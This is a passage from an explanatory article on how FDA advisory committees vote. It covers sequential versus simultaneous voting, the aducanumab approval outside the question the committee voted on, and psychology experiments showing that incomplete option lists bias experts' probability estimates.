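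Before the reform, 27 of the 70 drugs in the study (39%) had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. A drug that starts with a boxed warning can't receive its first one later, so this shift alone could remove some of the riskiest drugs from the comparison. The committees may have become better at spotting dangers, as the study argues, but the FDA may also have become more willing to put warnings on new drugs, whatever its committees said.

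The later drugs had also been on sale for less time, so problems had less time to emerge. The researchers therefore used a Cox model, which compares drugs at the same length of time after approval. The estimated risk of a first boxed warning was 0.063 times its earlier level, a fall of 94%. That is a very large effect for a voting procedure, and the estimate rests on only 20 warnings and adjusts for more than a dozen other variables, so its direction is more believable than its size. The ratio was 0.25 for withdrawals and 4.7 for strengthened warnings, which would mean an increase in the latter, but neither result was statistically significant. The model also can't correct for the FDA being quicker to issue warnings in some years than in others.

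A committee can avoid recommending bad drugs by rejecting nearly everything, including good ones. The study could not count wrongly rejected drugs, because few of them reach the market, where their safety would become known. Instead, it checked whether the committees had become stricter. They recommended 67% of drugs before the reform and 72% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the committees became more cautious overall, provided that the drugs they reviewed were about as good in both periods.

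### How many votes were copied

Newham and Midjord tried to measure copying directly. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014. Members voted sequentially on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on 438. Unanimity fell from 48% under sequential voting to 29% under simultaneous voting, much as in the other study. They then built a statistical model of how members decide.

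In the model, each question has a right answer, and each member forms a private view that is wrong 20% of the time. Members vote yes if they think the chance that yes is right is above a threshold, estimated at 58%. Newham and Midjord estimate that 48% of members also take account of the votes already cast, while the rest rely on their private view alone. The share who consider earlier votes is higher among temporary members (55%) than among regular ones (38%).

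Only about 9% of sequential votes are herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without hearing the earlier votes. The two figures are compatible because members often listen to others' votes without changing their own.

Suppose three members have each heard one colleague vote yes. Each treats that vote as independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, which multiplies their odds in favour of yes by four.

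- The first privately puts the chance that yes is right at 70%. The colleague's vote raises it to about 90%, and the member votes yes, as they would have done anyway.
- The second starts at 30% and would have voted no. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, or about 63%, which is above the threshold, so the member switches to yes.
- The third starts at 10%. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, and the member still votes no.

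All three listened, but only the second cast a herd vote. Members who pay attention to earlier votes appear to change their own a little less than one time in five (9% divided by 48%).

A few changed votes can still have a large effect on unanimity. On a committee of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, and one vote can turn a 10–1 result into 11–0. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees that initially leaned towards yes, sequential voting raised the share of unanimous results from 28.5% to 42.6%. It also made the simulated committees less accurate, which Newham and Midjord trace to rare cases in which the first few voters are wrong and others follow them. Accuracy fell most when the members' private information was poor.

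However, the model infers these changed votes from the order of the votes; no one observed them. The model leaves out discussion and treats members' private views as independent, so if members came to share an error during the discussion, it might wrongly count this as copying.

If members copy earlier votes, later voters should also be more likely to match the vote before theirs, since they have more votes to follow. Newham and Midjord's simpler regressions show only faint signs of this. Each further seat along the table raised the chance of matching the previous vote by about 0.4 percentage points more under sequential voting than under simultaneous voting, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Newham and Midjord describe the regressions as consistent with herding but not conclusive, which is why they built the model.

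### Speaking order

Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, studied split votes between 1997 and 2005 on the Circulatory System Devices Panel, the medical device panel that later considered the Symplicity catheter. Members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority. When the panel voted in turn, members who voted later were also more often in the minority. Copying would not produce this pattern, because later voters had heard more of the other votes and had the best opportunity to join the majority.

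The effect of speaking order also appeared in meetings where the panel voted simultaneously (P = 0.045, compared with P = 0.0058 for sequential votes). Those meetings took place before the 2007 reform, so at least one panel had already used simultaneous voting. The *Management Science* study treats all votes before August 2007 as sequential. If it includes these meetings, it probably slightly underestimates the effect of switching to simultaneous voting.

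Members' seats determined when they spoke. In *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making Applied to FDA Medical Device Panels*, a doctoral thesis on the same panel, Broniatowski (2010) notes that the chair set the order in which members asked questions. Of 37 meetings, 17 ended in a split vote. The pattern was clear in the ten where the panel voted against the device, but not statistically significant in the seven where it voted in favour.

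Broniatowski suggests that late speakers tend to end up in the minority because early speakers decide what the panel talks about. Members of the minority spoke for about as long as the majority did, but were more likely to raise topics that no one took up afterwards. When he removed the fixed speaking order from a computer simulation of the panel, the tendency disappeared. The simulation shows that his explanation could work, but a chair might also leave people with unusual concerns until last. Newham and Midjord found no link on drug committees between voting order and members' education or regular membership, but such data wouldn't capture a chair's expectations about who will object.

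Panel members who speak more do not seem to win over the majority. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings held between 2011 and 2016, after the reform. Each additional 100 words a member spoke was associated with about 4% higher odds that the member would dissent or abstain, probably because people with doubts have more to ask.

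### Copying or poorer discussion

Both explanations support simultaneous voting, so the FDA can defend its reform without knowing which is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* recommends that the agency revise its non-binding guidance to eliminate sequential voting. But the two explanations have different implications for the rest of the procedure.

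If copying is the main problem, members must not learn how others have voted until they have cast their own votes. A show of hands is then risky because members can look around before raising a hand. Announcing the result of one question before the committee votes on the next is also risky. The rule would still work if it were announced just before the vote, or if members voted by post without meeting.

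If the main problem is poor discussion, a postal vote would lose most of the committee's value. Members would need to know from the start that they will vote simultaneously, because knowing this gives them a reason to question one another. The FDA already tells chairs to announce the voting method at the beginning of the meeting. It could test the two explanations, copying and poor discussion, by having some chairs, chosen at random, announce the method only after the discussion. Members could not copy one another's votes in either case, so any difference in the votes would have to come from the discussion.

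The explanations may also be connected. Saab's *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* finds that members conformed to earlier votes under the old system, but that good discussion counteracted this. A member who has learned little from the discussion has more reason to follow colleagues. That fits Newham and Midjord's finding that sequential voting does most harm when private information is poor. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, which models how FDA committees learn, finds that discussion makes their decisions significantly more accurate, though changing the rules of discussion does not always improve results.

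Neither explanation covers speaking order, which seems to matter even when everyone votes at once. Gaffney (2013) suggests in *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* that the FDA consider choosing the order at random. The first speaker might still influence the rest, but the chair would no longer decide who that was. If late speakers then stopped ending up in the minority, that would suggest that chairs had been placing likely dissenters last, but if the pattern continued, speaking late would itself be the disadvantage.

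## The aducanumab vote and the approval route left off the ballot

A better voting procedure can't help if an agency never asks its committee the decisive question. On 6 November 2020, eleven outside experts on an FDA committee voted on the evidence for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and none accepted the main case for it. Seven months later, the FDA approved the drug through a different legal route that the committee had not voted on.

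Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers disagreed about whether clearing the plaques slows the disease. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. In a later analysis of fuller data, Study 302 looked positive, but Study 301 remained negative. The review *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Study 302 suggested a 22% relative benefit on a dementia score at the high dose.

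### Four questions

The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) let members answer each question yes, no or uncertain. Oakes (2020) reported the vote counts in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard for Study 301, is Study 302 strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support the drug's effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
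| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all this, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA had a legal reason to ask about Study 302 alone. It normally requires two good trials, but one large trial can be enough if its results are strong. But Biogen had run two trials, and the FDA was asking about the better one. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, it has a 4.9% chance of looking effective in at least one of two, so choosing the better trial afterwards nearly doubles the risk of a false positive. Michael Gold, the committee's non-voting industry representative, objected that nobody could separate two trials with the same design. We can't tell from the vote count whether the eight who voted no agreed with him or found Study 302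 weak on its own.

The fourth question had a different fault. It asked members to judge Study 302 "in light of" exploratory analyses, the results of Study 103 and the drug's biological effect, as if these had strengthened the case. But in earlier votes, no member had called Study 103 supportive, and only five had accepted that there was strong evidence of a biological effect. Members who rejected the premise could only vote no and explain why afterwards.

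Several did, and they also criticised how the FDA had presented the evidence. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the presentation one-sided and complained that Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who had found no compelling evidence of benefit, had not given one of his own.

### Approval by another route

On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval, which it can give to drugs for serious diseases before anyone has confirmed that patients benefit. The drug must have a demonstrated effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit, and that effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain.

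Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair the same day. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), he wrote that the conflicting trials had left the clinical benefit uncertain, and that discussing this had led the FDA to reconsider accelerated approval. He acknowledged that the committee had "not directly discussed" that route, because the meeting had focused on clinical benefit.

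Dunn had told the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce quote the remark in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), their report on an 18-month inquiry. The members at the meeting had therefore been told that the missing option was not under consideration, so their case differs from the laboratory finding that people tend to overlook what is missing from a list of options.

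Three members resigned. In July, those three and four other members published a protest in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Revisiting FDA approval of aducanumab* (Alexander, Knopman and colleagues, 2021). Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, summarises their two main complaints. The FDA had never told the committee that accelerated approval was possible or asked for its view, and the agency lacked good evidence for using plaque as a surrogate. Changes in a good surrogate should track changes in patients' condition, but an FDA statistical review had found no such correlation for amyloid. The seven also argued, according to Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA*, that more than two dozen treatments based on the amyloid theory had reached late-stage trials and none had shown a meaningful benefit.

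Dunn and his colleagues defended the approval in a medical journal the same month. They argued that the evidence strongly suggested a benefit but was partly contradictory, that patients urgently needed treatment, and that Congress had created accelerated approval for such situations (Craven, 2021, *FDA defends Aduhelm's accelerated approval, while others call for reform*). The FDA later told the House committees that it had also relied on trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, some of whose results had appeared after the November meeting.

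Those results are the FDA's best reason for not treating the November vote as final, but they are also a reason to have called the committee back. Donanemab's first results came out in January 2021, five months before the approval, and the FDA's position in its guidance at the time was that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using such a marker as a surrogate.

### Inferring an answer to the missing question

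The vote partly answers the first half of the accelerated approval test. Five members saw strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, six were uncertain and nobody voted no. Oakes reports that members agreed amyloid had clearly fallen, so they might have voted yes on a narrower question about plaque alone.

The committee did not vote on the second half, whether less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline. Accelerated approval exists for drugs whose benefit is uncertain, so a member could consistently have rejected Study 302 as proof of benefit and still supported that route. The ten "no" votes therefore don't show that those members opposed accelerated approval, the route the FDA took.

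The votes are still relevant to the approval because the FDA did not defend it on plaque alone. The agency also argued that the trials strongly suggested a clinical benefit, and the evidence for that came mainly from Study 302, which ten members had declined to treat as primary evidence. The protest shows that several members also rejected the surrogate. However, its signatories chose to sign and wrote after a public controversy had begun, so it can't show how all eleven would have voted in November.

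The FDA could have asked the committee one more question, with the same three answer choices, about whether the reduction in amyloid plaque was reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. If the FDA considered accelerated approval only after the meeting, it could have asked the committee then.

### What the inquiries found

According to the congressional inquiry, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year before Biogen applied for approval. They then wrote a joint briefing document for the committee, a format that the FDA had previously used only for cancer drugs. The FDA asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the evidence, saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review found the contacts with Biogen unusually extensive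 but appropriate. However, it concluded that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's own reviewers disagreed.

The inquiry also found that the FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, until an internal expert council gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April 2021. Three weeks later, officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval. The council had not discussed that option either. At the decisive briefing, the director of the biostatistics office dissented, arguing that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.

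The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) then looked for similar problems in other accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), reviewed 24 accelerated approvals, including aducanumab's, and raised concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, an advisory committee or both. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal accelerated approval council must advise on a drug, but the FDA disagreed.

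Aducanumab failed commercially. It earned $3 million in 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which left open whether the drug helps patients. Evidence from similar drugs has been mixed. In late 2022 lecanemab slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, while gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed in two trials.

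### How often the FDA follows its committees

Aducanumab was an unusual case, because the FDA's decisions usually agree with its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* compared 298 committee recommendations from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions and found that the two matched 88% of the time. It also cites a separate analysis of 133 approval decisions from 2017 to 2022, which found 86% agreement. Two older studies found disagreement in 22% and 28% of cases.

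For new drugs, the picture depends on when one checks.

| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later committee vote replaced.)

The FDA approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against, but the median gap between the vote and approval was 700 days, and the company may have had new evidence by then. The agency rarely went back to the committee first. It did so for six drugs that committees had rejected, and each time the second vote was in favour.

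The 88% agreement rate also partly reflects how often the FDA approves new drugs. By November 2022 it had approved 162 of the 207 in the last column, so always predicting approval would have been right 78% of the time. The votes are a better predictor than that, mostly because approval is much less likely after a "no" vote.

The study offers three explanations for why the FDA and its committees agree: committees persuade the FDA, members predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges meetings to get the answer it wants. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these, so it doesn't show how much influence committees have. The aducanumab meeting shows that the FDA doesn't always get the answer it wants, since its framing favoured the drug and members still voted against it.

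The wording of the questions makes such counts harder to interpret. Some committees vote on whether to approve a drug, others on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and a few on whether to delay approval until a trial finishes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined 990 explanations that members of the cancer drug committee gave for their votes. Members expressed difficulty choosing between yes and no in only 9.3% of them. The estimated rate was 4.4% for direct questions about approval, about five percentage points higher for questions about benefits and risks, and about 15 points higher for questions about withdrawing an approved use. One member thought a drug worked and deserved approval, but complained that the question was about something else.

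Greenberg and colleagues conclude that a yes/no vote usually captures members' views accurately. But those are views on the question asked, which may be the wrong question even if it is easy to answer. Ten of eleven members gave the same answer to the last aducanumab question.

### Whether committees should vote

Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2022 to January 2025, argued that committees need not vote at every meeting and once suggested that it might be better for them to discuss products without voting on them. A tally can distract from the reasons behind the votes, and many people read the aducanumab tally as a verdict on an approval route that the committee had not considered.

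Committee members mostly want to keep the vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of 30 current and former members gave voting the highest score for importance. A separate survey of more than 400 by the consultancy 3D Communications found that 95% wanted to retain votes on benefits and risks. These figures are weak evidence that votes improve decisions, because people who have served on a committee have an interest in its influence. A better argument is that the result of a vote is hard to reinterpret. Without one, the FDA could have described the aducanumab discussion as a range of views, and the public would have had to read a day's transcript to learn that nobody accepted the main case for the drug.

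George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, went further in September 2025. He told KFF Health News that meetings on individual drugs were redundant because the agency now published its rejection letters (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let the agency gather advice before it decides, which a letter explaining the decision can't do. Publishing rejection letters would also not have helped with aducanumab, because the FDA approved it.

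Tidmarsh wanted committees to consider general questions instead, such as what to measure in trials of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. This part of his proposal addresses the gap in the aducanumab case. The question of whether amyloid is an acceptable surrogate affected at least three companies' drugs, and a committee could have advised on it before any of them came up for approval, though someone would still have had to judge the data on each drug.

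### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The investment bank Jefferies, using a narrower count, found seven in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven cases. It approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603, from the Japanese company Seikagaku, after a positive one. The disagreement rate was 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. With only seven cases, though, three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16%.

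No committee then considered a drug application for nine months, until 30 April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* links the gap partly to staff losses and changes of leadership. Meetings became more frequent after Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. On 29 July a committee voted 9–3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA and the manufacturer, Capricor, disagreed at the meeting about which statistical analysis and even which outcome the committee should judge, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. Heffernan's investment article *KXCO's Model Books Are Three for Three on FDA Decisions* reports that the FDA refused the drug on 20 November.

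The FDA has also had trouble finding suitable members. Shortly before the deramiocel meeting, the committee had only four standing members, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, so its advice depended heavily on whom the FDA invited for the day. Also in July, a different panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides that, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, lack substantive evidence that they work or are safe. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before that meeting.

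The FDA began a national drive to recruit advisory committee members on 30 September. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) notes that candidates for voting seats nominated by 30 November would get first consideration. It is less clear who will decide how to use the new members. Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026) reported on 1 December that the agency was again under temporary leadership, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

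## Experiments on option lists with items removed

The aducanumab committee had a reason to ignore the route missing from its ballot. More often, nobody mentions what a list leaves out, and the panel has to notice the omission itself. The usual safeguard is a catch-all option, such as "all other causes", which covers everything not listed. It makes the list formally complete, so the probabilities can add up to 100%. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people assign far too little probability to it.

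### Why a car fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The battery branch included lights left on and cold weather.

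Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. All the students read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. They then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

A student who kept the missing causes in mind would add their share to "all other problems". On the full tree, the starting system, ignition and mischief together received 39.0% and "all other problems" received 7.8%, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% when those three branches were removed, but it rose only to 14.0%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three researchers, gives the full results, including those for a group of professional mechanics.

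| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% | 10.8% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% | 24.8% | removed |
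| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% | 2.5% | removed |
| **All other problems** | **7.8%** | **14.0%** | **22.7%** | **6.0%** | **21.5%** |
| Consistent share for "all other" | | 46.8% | 61.1% | | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The mechanics did slightly better than that description suggests. They gave the catch-all about half of what it should have had, while students who saw the same pruned tree gave it less than a third. With only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference could be due to chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned list, though they still adjusted too little.

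The "consistent share" is derived from the full-tree group's answers and may not match how often cars break down for those reasons. Seeing mischief on a diagram may have led students to overestimate how often it is the cause. The experiment shows that the list changed the students' estimates and that at least one of the two groups was wrong.

In a second study, the team got the same result and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely. For a safety analyst, this may be the more serious error, because an incomplete list makes the whole system look safer.

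### Why the missing share disappears

Much of the students' behaviour looks like plain forgetting. If they had ignored the three missing branches and scaled up the other four entries to total 100%, the full-tree figures would have become 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for other engine problems and 12.8% for the catch-all. The students who saw that pruned tree gave 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%. The other pruned tree fits less well, since forgetting would have left 16.7% in the catch-all and the students put 22.7% there. That tree left out the battery, which is probably the hardest cause to forget.

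*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested forgetting, which it called availability, against two other possible explanations.

- **Ambiguity.** The boundaries between branches may be unclear. A student who thinks of a loose ignition wire might count it under "battery", which also includes loose connections, and the catch-all then loses a cause that the student did remember.
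- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes.

If panellists give the catch-all a low figure because they find the list credible, that is not obviously a mistake. A list drawn up by competent engineers is some evidence about what matters, and a panel often has good reason to trust the people who wrote its questions. But the list can mislead the panel if the organisers cut it for a reason unrelated to the items' importance, such as keeping the form to one page.

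### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The theory's central assumption is that splitting a category into named parts, which they call unpacking, generally raises its total support. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident".

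Suppose four possible causes of a fault each have a support of 10 when named. Someone judging one of them against "anything else" should compare 10 with 30. If they give "anything else" a support of only 20, they will judge the probability to be 10/30, or 33%, instead of 25%. If four people each judge a different cause this way, their probabilities will add up to 133%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found such an excess among 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. The physicians read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital alive but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These outcomes cover every possibility, so the averages should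 add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

The researchers tested whether people overrate whatever they are asked about. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that the same patient would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Support theory predicts a total near 100% because both groups compared the same two descriptions. The result counts against general overrating and against the idea that people take the question as a hint, since either should have raised both answers.

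The study most similar to the fault tree experiments involved 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. They read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half of them divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses to choose from: appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. On the long list, it and the three added diagnoses together received 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors certainly knew about appendicitis, the textbook cause of pain in that spot, but they still gave it too little probability when it wasn't listed separately.

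### The pull towards equal shares

Another bias depends on how many entries the list has. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the listed categories. They attribute this to people starting from equal shares, called the ignorance prior, and then adjusting too little for what they know. People's answers therefore depend on how the organisers divided up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

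The effect can appear without any list. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked some students how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes (it will or it won't) and the second suggests seven. Across three such questions, 49% of answers to the second wording matched an even split among all the candidates, compared with 19% for the first. Forgetting cannot explain this, because people already know the days of the week.

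*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats such a judgement as a mixture of belief and equal shares. In a simple version, the stated probability is

P = a × b + (1 − a) × k/n

where b is what the person would say if the list had no effect, a is the weight on that belief, n is the number of entries, and k is the number of entries that make up the event.

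Take an engineer who believes that software causes 10% of an infusion pump's failures and gives that belief a weight of 0.7.

- If the list has two entries, "software" and "anything else", the engineer says 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1/2 = 22%.
- If the list has five, "software", "battery", "motor", "tubing" and "anything else", the engineer says 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1/5 = 13%.

The engineer has learned nothing about software between the two answers. The longer list gives a more accurate answer here because one fifth happens to be closer to 10% than one half. For a cause responsible for 60% of failures, the two-entry list would give the more accurate answer.

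The formula gets the direction of the Stanford doctors' bias right, but their answers show that it is a poor tool for working out what an expert believes. "Neither gastroenteritis nor ectopic pregnancy" was one of three entries on the short list and four of six on the long one, so its equal shares are 33% and 67%. The doctors gave it 50% and 69% on average, from which the formula implies a belief of about 72% and a very high weight of 57% on equal shares. But doctors with the short list gave ectopic pregnancy 19%, and a 57% weight on its equal share of 33% already produces that 19%. The formula therefore implies that they believed ectopic pregnancy had no chance, which is absurd for this patient.

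A pull towards equal shares also can't account for the fault-tree results on its own. A mixture of a 47% belief and a 25% equal share has to fall between the two, but the students gave the catch-all 14%, and the other pruned-tree students and the mechanics also gave it less than 25%. All three groups would have come closer by dividing the total equally among the four entries. They must have overlooked some of the missing causes, or assigned them to other branches, before any pull towards equal shares took effect.

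Partition dependence has replicated fairly well, though with smaller effects. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. The effect reappeared for questions about the hottest day and a college lacrosse title. It also reappeared for a question about a job applicant's chances, in which people were told that 10 of 100 applicants would get offers and were shown part of a reference letter. In the original version of that study, the median estimate was 40% under one wording and 23% under the other. The effect did not reappear consistently for a question about share prices or for a choice between a sure reward and a bet. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, an editor's assessment of the replication, Espinosa (2025) counts seven effects in the same direction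 as the originals but smaller, one of similar size and two indistinguishable from zero.

### What reduces the bias

Longer lists lead people to consider causes they would otherwise neglect, as the studies of the fault tree and the Stanford doctors both show, but they also give the organisers more influence. Fischhoff and colleagues found that presenting one branch as two raised its perceived importance, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. An organiser who splits "software" into three entries and leaves "operator error" whole will therefore tend to shift blame towards software. Redelmeier and colleagues sensibly advise comparing possibilities described at similar levels of detail, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

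Mild warnings seem to do little. The fault-tree instructions already included a warning that the list was probably incomplete. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, yet their average probabilities still added up to 164%. Specifying how much was missing would presumably work better, but organisers who knew that could add the missing entries instead.

Changing the form of the answer has only partly helped. Experts allowed to give a range could in principle express their ignorance by making it wide, but *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities still depended on how the possibilities were divided. *Support Theory* reports that the excess from unpacking is smaller when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities. That is a reason to ask "how many in 100?", but participants in the fault-tree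 study answered that question and their estimates for the catch-all were still far too low.

Another possible remedy is to have experts add their own options before they judge any. None of these experiments tested this, but their results suggest it should help with forgetting, especially if each expert writes down causes before seeing the official list and the organisers then give every addition its own line. The whole panel would then see the ignition system even if only one member remembered it. Adding options would not remove the tendency to give each entry an equal share, since each addition changes the number of entries, and it can't supply a cause that the entire panel has overlooked.

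Using several different lists is easier to justify as a way to detect the effect of wording than as a way to correct it. If half a panel had the Stanford short list and half the long one, the organisers would see 50% and 69% and know that their wording had shifted the answer by about 19 percentage points. Averaging the two figures would hide that shift. If the lists produced the same answer, the organisers could worry less about which one they had chosen. With eleven experts, though, each half is so small that ordinary disagreement could easily obscure the difference.

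### From probabilities to decisions

Misjudging a probability changes a vote only if the error moves the estimate across the voter's threshold. A doctor who would order another test if the chance of "none of the above" was above 40% would order it after seeing either Stanford list. If the threshold were 60%, the doctor might order it only after seeing the long list.

The evidence that lists change decisions is weaker than the evidence that they change probabilities. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. The paper reports p < 0.05, but if the two groups were equal in size, an ordinary two-sided comparison of those percentages gives about 0.09. The students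 may also have taken a list of alarming diagnoses as a hint from their examiners. The experiment doesn't show which group was right either, since an unnecessary scan has drawbacks too.

The share-price bet comes closer to comparing a yes/no question with several alternatives. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between a sure reward and a bet on General Motors, one of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. When the bet was worded as General Motors shares rising more than any other company's in the index, which suggests a yes/no question, 23% took it. When it was worded as the biggest riser being General Motors, which suggests 30 candidates, 11% did. The difference just misses significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.051), and it is one of the results Ding and Feldman could not reproduce. Their failure isn't conclusive, because their participants had no money at stake, unlike some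 in the original study.

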